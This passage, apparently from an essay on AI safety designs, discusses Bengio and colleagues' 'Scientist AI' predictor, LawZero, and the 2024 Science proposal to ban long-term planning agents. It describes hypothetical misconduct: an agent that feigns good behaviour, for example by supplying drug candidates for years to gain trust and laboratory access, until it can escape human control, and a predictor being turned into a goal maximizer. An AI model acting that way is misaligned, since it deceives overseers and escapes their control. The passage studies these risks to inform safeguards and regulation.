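In 2025, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed limiting a system to explaining and predicting. Their "Scientist AI" would have a world model, which generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. Both parts would represent their own uncertainty, and neither would have goals in the world.

The research team would ask this system how likely each drug candidate was to kill the bacterium and how likely it was to harm patients. The team would then choose a candidate itself. Unlike BoMAI, the system would get no reward for pleasing the people who read its answers, so it would have no incentive to sound convincing.

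The proposal is a research plan, and its safety depends on whether training produces a predictor without goals of its own. The predictor's answers are supposed to approach the Bayesian ideal as computing power grows, so they would become accurate only eventually. In June 2025, Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop the idea.

Even a perfect predictor would leave one danger, because a short program could turn it into an agent that maximizes a goal, though the predictor itself has none. The program would use the predictor to find which of a million actions was most likely to achieve the goal, carry out that action and repeat. Bengio and his co-authors also want to use the predictor as a guardrail that blocks other agents' harmful actions. For this, it would have to be right about actions that nobody has tried, and Entered and Stored disagreed about such actions.

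### A ban on long-term planners

None of these designs stops someone else from building an ordinary maximizer. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, April 2024), Cohen, Noam Kolt, Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell proposed that governments prohibit developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. These are, roughly, systems that choose plans by how well they expect each plan to serve a goal over a long period. They also proposed strict controls on the resources needed to build such agents.

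They argue for a ban because they doubt that safety tests would work. A capable agent that expects to gain from escaping human control has a reason to behave well until it can escape. A long-term planner might supply excellent drug candidates for years to earn trust and access to more laboratories. A test would reveal little unless it gave the agent a real chance to escape, which would be dangerous.

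The proposal addresses a problem that no theorem about BoMAI can solve, which is that less restricted systems could outcompete it. A ban that countries enforced would remove the most dangerous competitors and make designs with limited goals more attractive. Whether people one day build practical versions of BoMAI therefore depends partly on politics.

Whether a ban on long-term planners would cover an agent also depends on how the law defines a long period. BoMAI plans only to the end of its episode, so a version with episodes of a few hours would probably be legal. The pessimistic agent plans for rewards that continue indefinitely, so a ban might cover it despite its lifetime guarantee. If a drug company kept BoMAI's episodes open until its clinical trials were over, the agent would be planning years ahead, and regulators would have to decide how long an episode could be before the agent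 counted as a long-term planner.
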